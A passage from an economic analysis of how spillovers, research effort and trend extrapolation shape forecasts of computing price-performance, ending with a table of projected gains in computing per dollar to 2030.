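Davidson faced a simpler version of the same choice when deciding which research to count in the 2023 model. The model counts semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022, but Davidson notes that one could instead count all research on computing and electronics, about $400 billion, or include materials science, because semiconductors depend on these fields in the long run. A wider count would include some of the spillovers, but it would leave less room for growth before spending reached the model's ceiling of about $2.5 trillion a year. Davidson thinks a narrow count, perhaps only of research on AI chips, is better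 for the next few years, when engineers can still adapt existing processes, and a wide count is better for periods long enough to need entirely new kinds of computer.

### When more effort brings in more outside knowledge

The correction for spillovers assumes that ideas from other fields reach chips at a rate that doesn't depend on chip research. But chip researchers may find these ideas by looking for them. With more people working on semiconductors, for example, somebody might have seen sooner that Kapitza's method of melting crystals could purify germanium.

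If chipmakers absorb outside knowledge in proportion to their own research effort, and absorbing it costs little, the return of 5.4 is correct. Half of the improvement comes from ideas that others paid for, but doubling chip research doubles the rate at which chipmakers absorb those ideas. A forecaster who cut the return to 2.7 would leave out this effect.

AI could strengthen this effect, since it can read and compare far more literature from every field than any researcher could. The return might then exceed its historical level for a while, as AI finds old ideas that chipmakers missed. After that, progress would again depend on how fast other fields produce new ones. Borrowed ideas also have to be adapted, which is harder than reading about them and took decades for ion implanters in chip factories.

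It is hard to tell from past growth which assumption is right, because chip research and knowledge in other fields both grew smoothly for decades. The years after 2008 are more useful because chip research slowed. Consider a forecaster in 2008 who knew that cumulative research would grow at only 0.054 a year over the next decade, and who used Davidson's return of 7.1 for 1970–2008. If the forecaster assumed that other fields had supplied half of the earlier growth and would keep contributing at the same rate, they would have predicted that price-performance would grow at about 0.50 a year. If they assumed absorption, where outside knowledge comes in only in proportion to chipmakers' effort, they would have predicted 0.38. The actual rate was 0.23. This only slightly favours absorption, because heat limits were also slowing processors and neither assumption allows for them.

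### Extending the trend instead

A forecaster can extrapolate the past trend in price-performance without deciding how much of the improvement came from chip research, spillovers or wide use. This works as long as those causes keep growing as they did before. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes computer scientists who project the trend in computing costs into the indefinite future.

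Extending a past trend fails when one of its causes changes. In 2008, extending the 1970–2008 trend would have predicted growth of 0.61 a year, or about 450 times as much computing per dollar by 2018. Davidson's effort model, given the actual growth in research, would have predicted about 46 times as much. The true gain was about tenfold. The effort model's prediction was still far too high, but it predicted more of the slowdown because it included the slower growth in research.

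Supercomputer speeds brought a smaller surprise of the same kind. According to Nordhaus, the speed of the fastest machines grew by 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016, reaching 93 million billion operations a second. At that pace, a machine would have passed a billion billion in 2020, but the first to do so in the same ranking, Frontier, came in 2022. Growth from 2016 to 2022 therefore averaged about 51 per cent a year.

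### Forecasts to 2030

Effort models can also be wrong, and Davidson's has so far underestimated improvement in the 2020s. It predicted that improvement in price-performance would keep slowing until AI investment took off, because growth in cumulative research was heading towards 4 to 5 per cent a year. With a return of 5.2, that implies improvement of 0.21 to 0.26 a year. Epoch AI measured 0.40 a year for the AI chips that companies bought in 2023–2025. Davidson had warned that counting only research on AI chips could reverse the forecast, because that research was growing faster. The two figures also measure different things, since Davidson's series follows the chips on the market, while Epoch AI's average follows the chips buyers chose and so rises when they switch to a better one.

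The table applies these rates to the five years from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The gains are simple projections, and the last row assumes that yearly research spending had been growing at 0.04 and starts to grow at 0.17 immediately.

| Basis of the forecast | Improvement rate | Gain in computing per dollar by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in AI chips, 2023–2025 | 0.40 | 7-fold (range 5 to 13) |
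| Trend in graphics processors, 2006–2022 | 0.28 | 4-fold |
| Return of 5.2, research growing at 0.04 | 0.21 | 3-fold |
| Return of 5.2, spending growth jumps to 0.17 | rises from 0.21 to 0.37 | 4-fold |

Which trend a forecaster uses matters about as much as whether they use a trend or a model. The figure of 49 per cent a year for AI chips comes from only twelve quarters and depends heavily on one product generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024. The measure also uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which few programs reach.

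Spillovers hardly affect forecasts to 2030. Even a sudden jump in the growth of research spending raises the gain only from 3-fold to 4-fold, because cumulative research changes slowly. Over fifteen or twenty years, the size of the return matters much more. Physical limits also start to matter, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could raise computing by about a millionfold before reaching them. That would take about 35 years at 0.40 a year, or about 15 years at 0.91.

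None of these forecasts accounts for the error that prices can add. Davidson's model leaves out the possibility that buyers bid up the price of computing, and the trend in AI chips includes whatever profit Nvidia was making at the time. The 2026 memory shortage has already raised the cost of one of the main parts of an AI chip. If it lasts into 2028, buyers could get much less computing per dollar than forecast, even if chip technology improves as expected.
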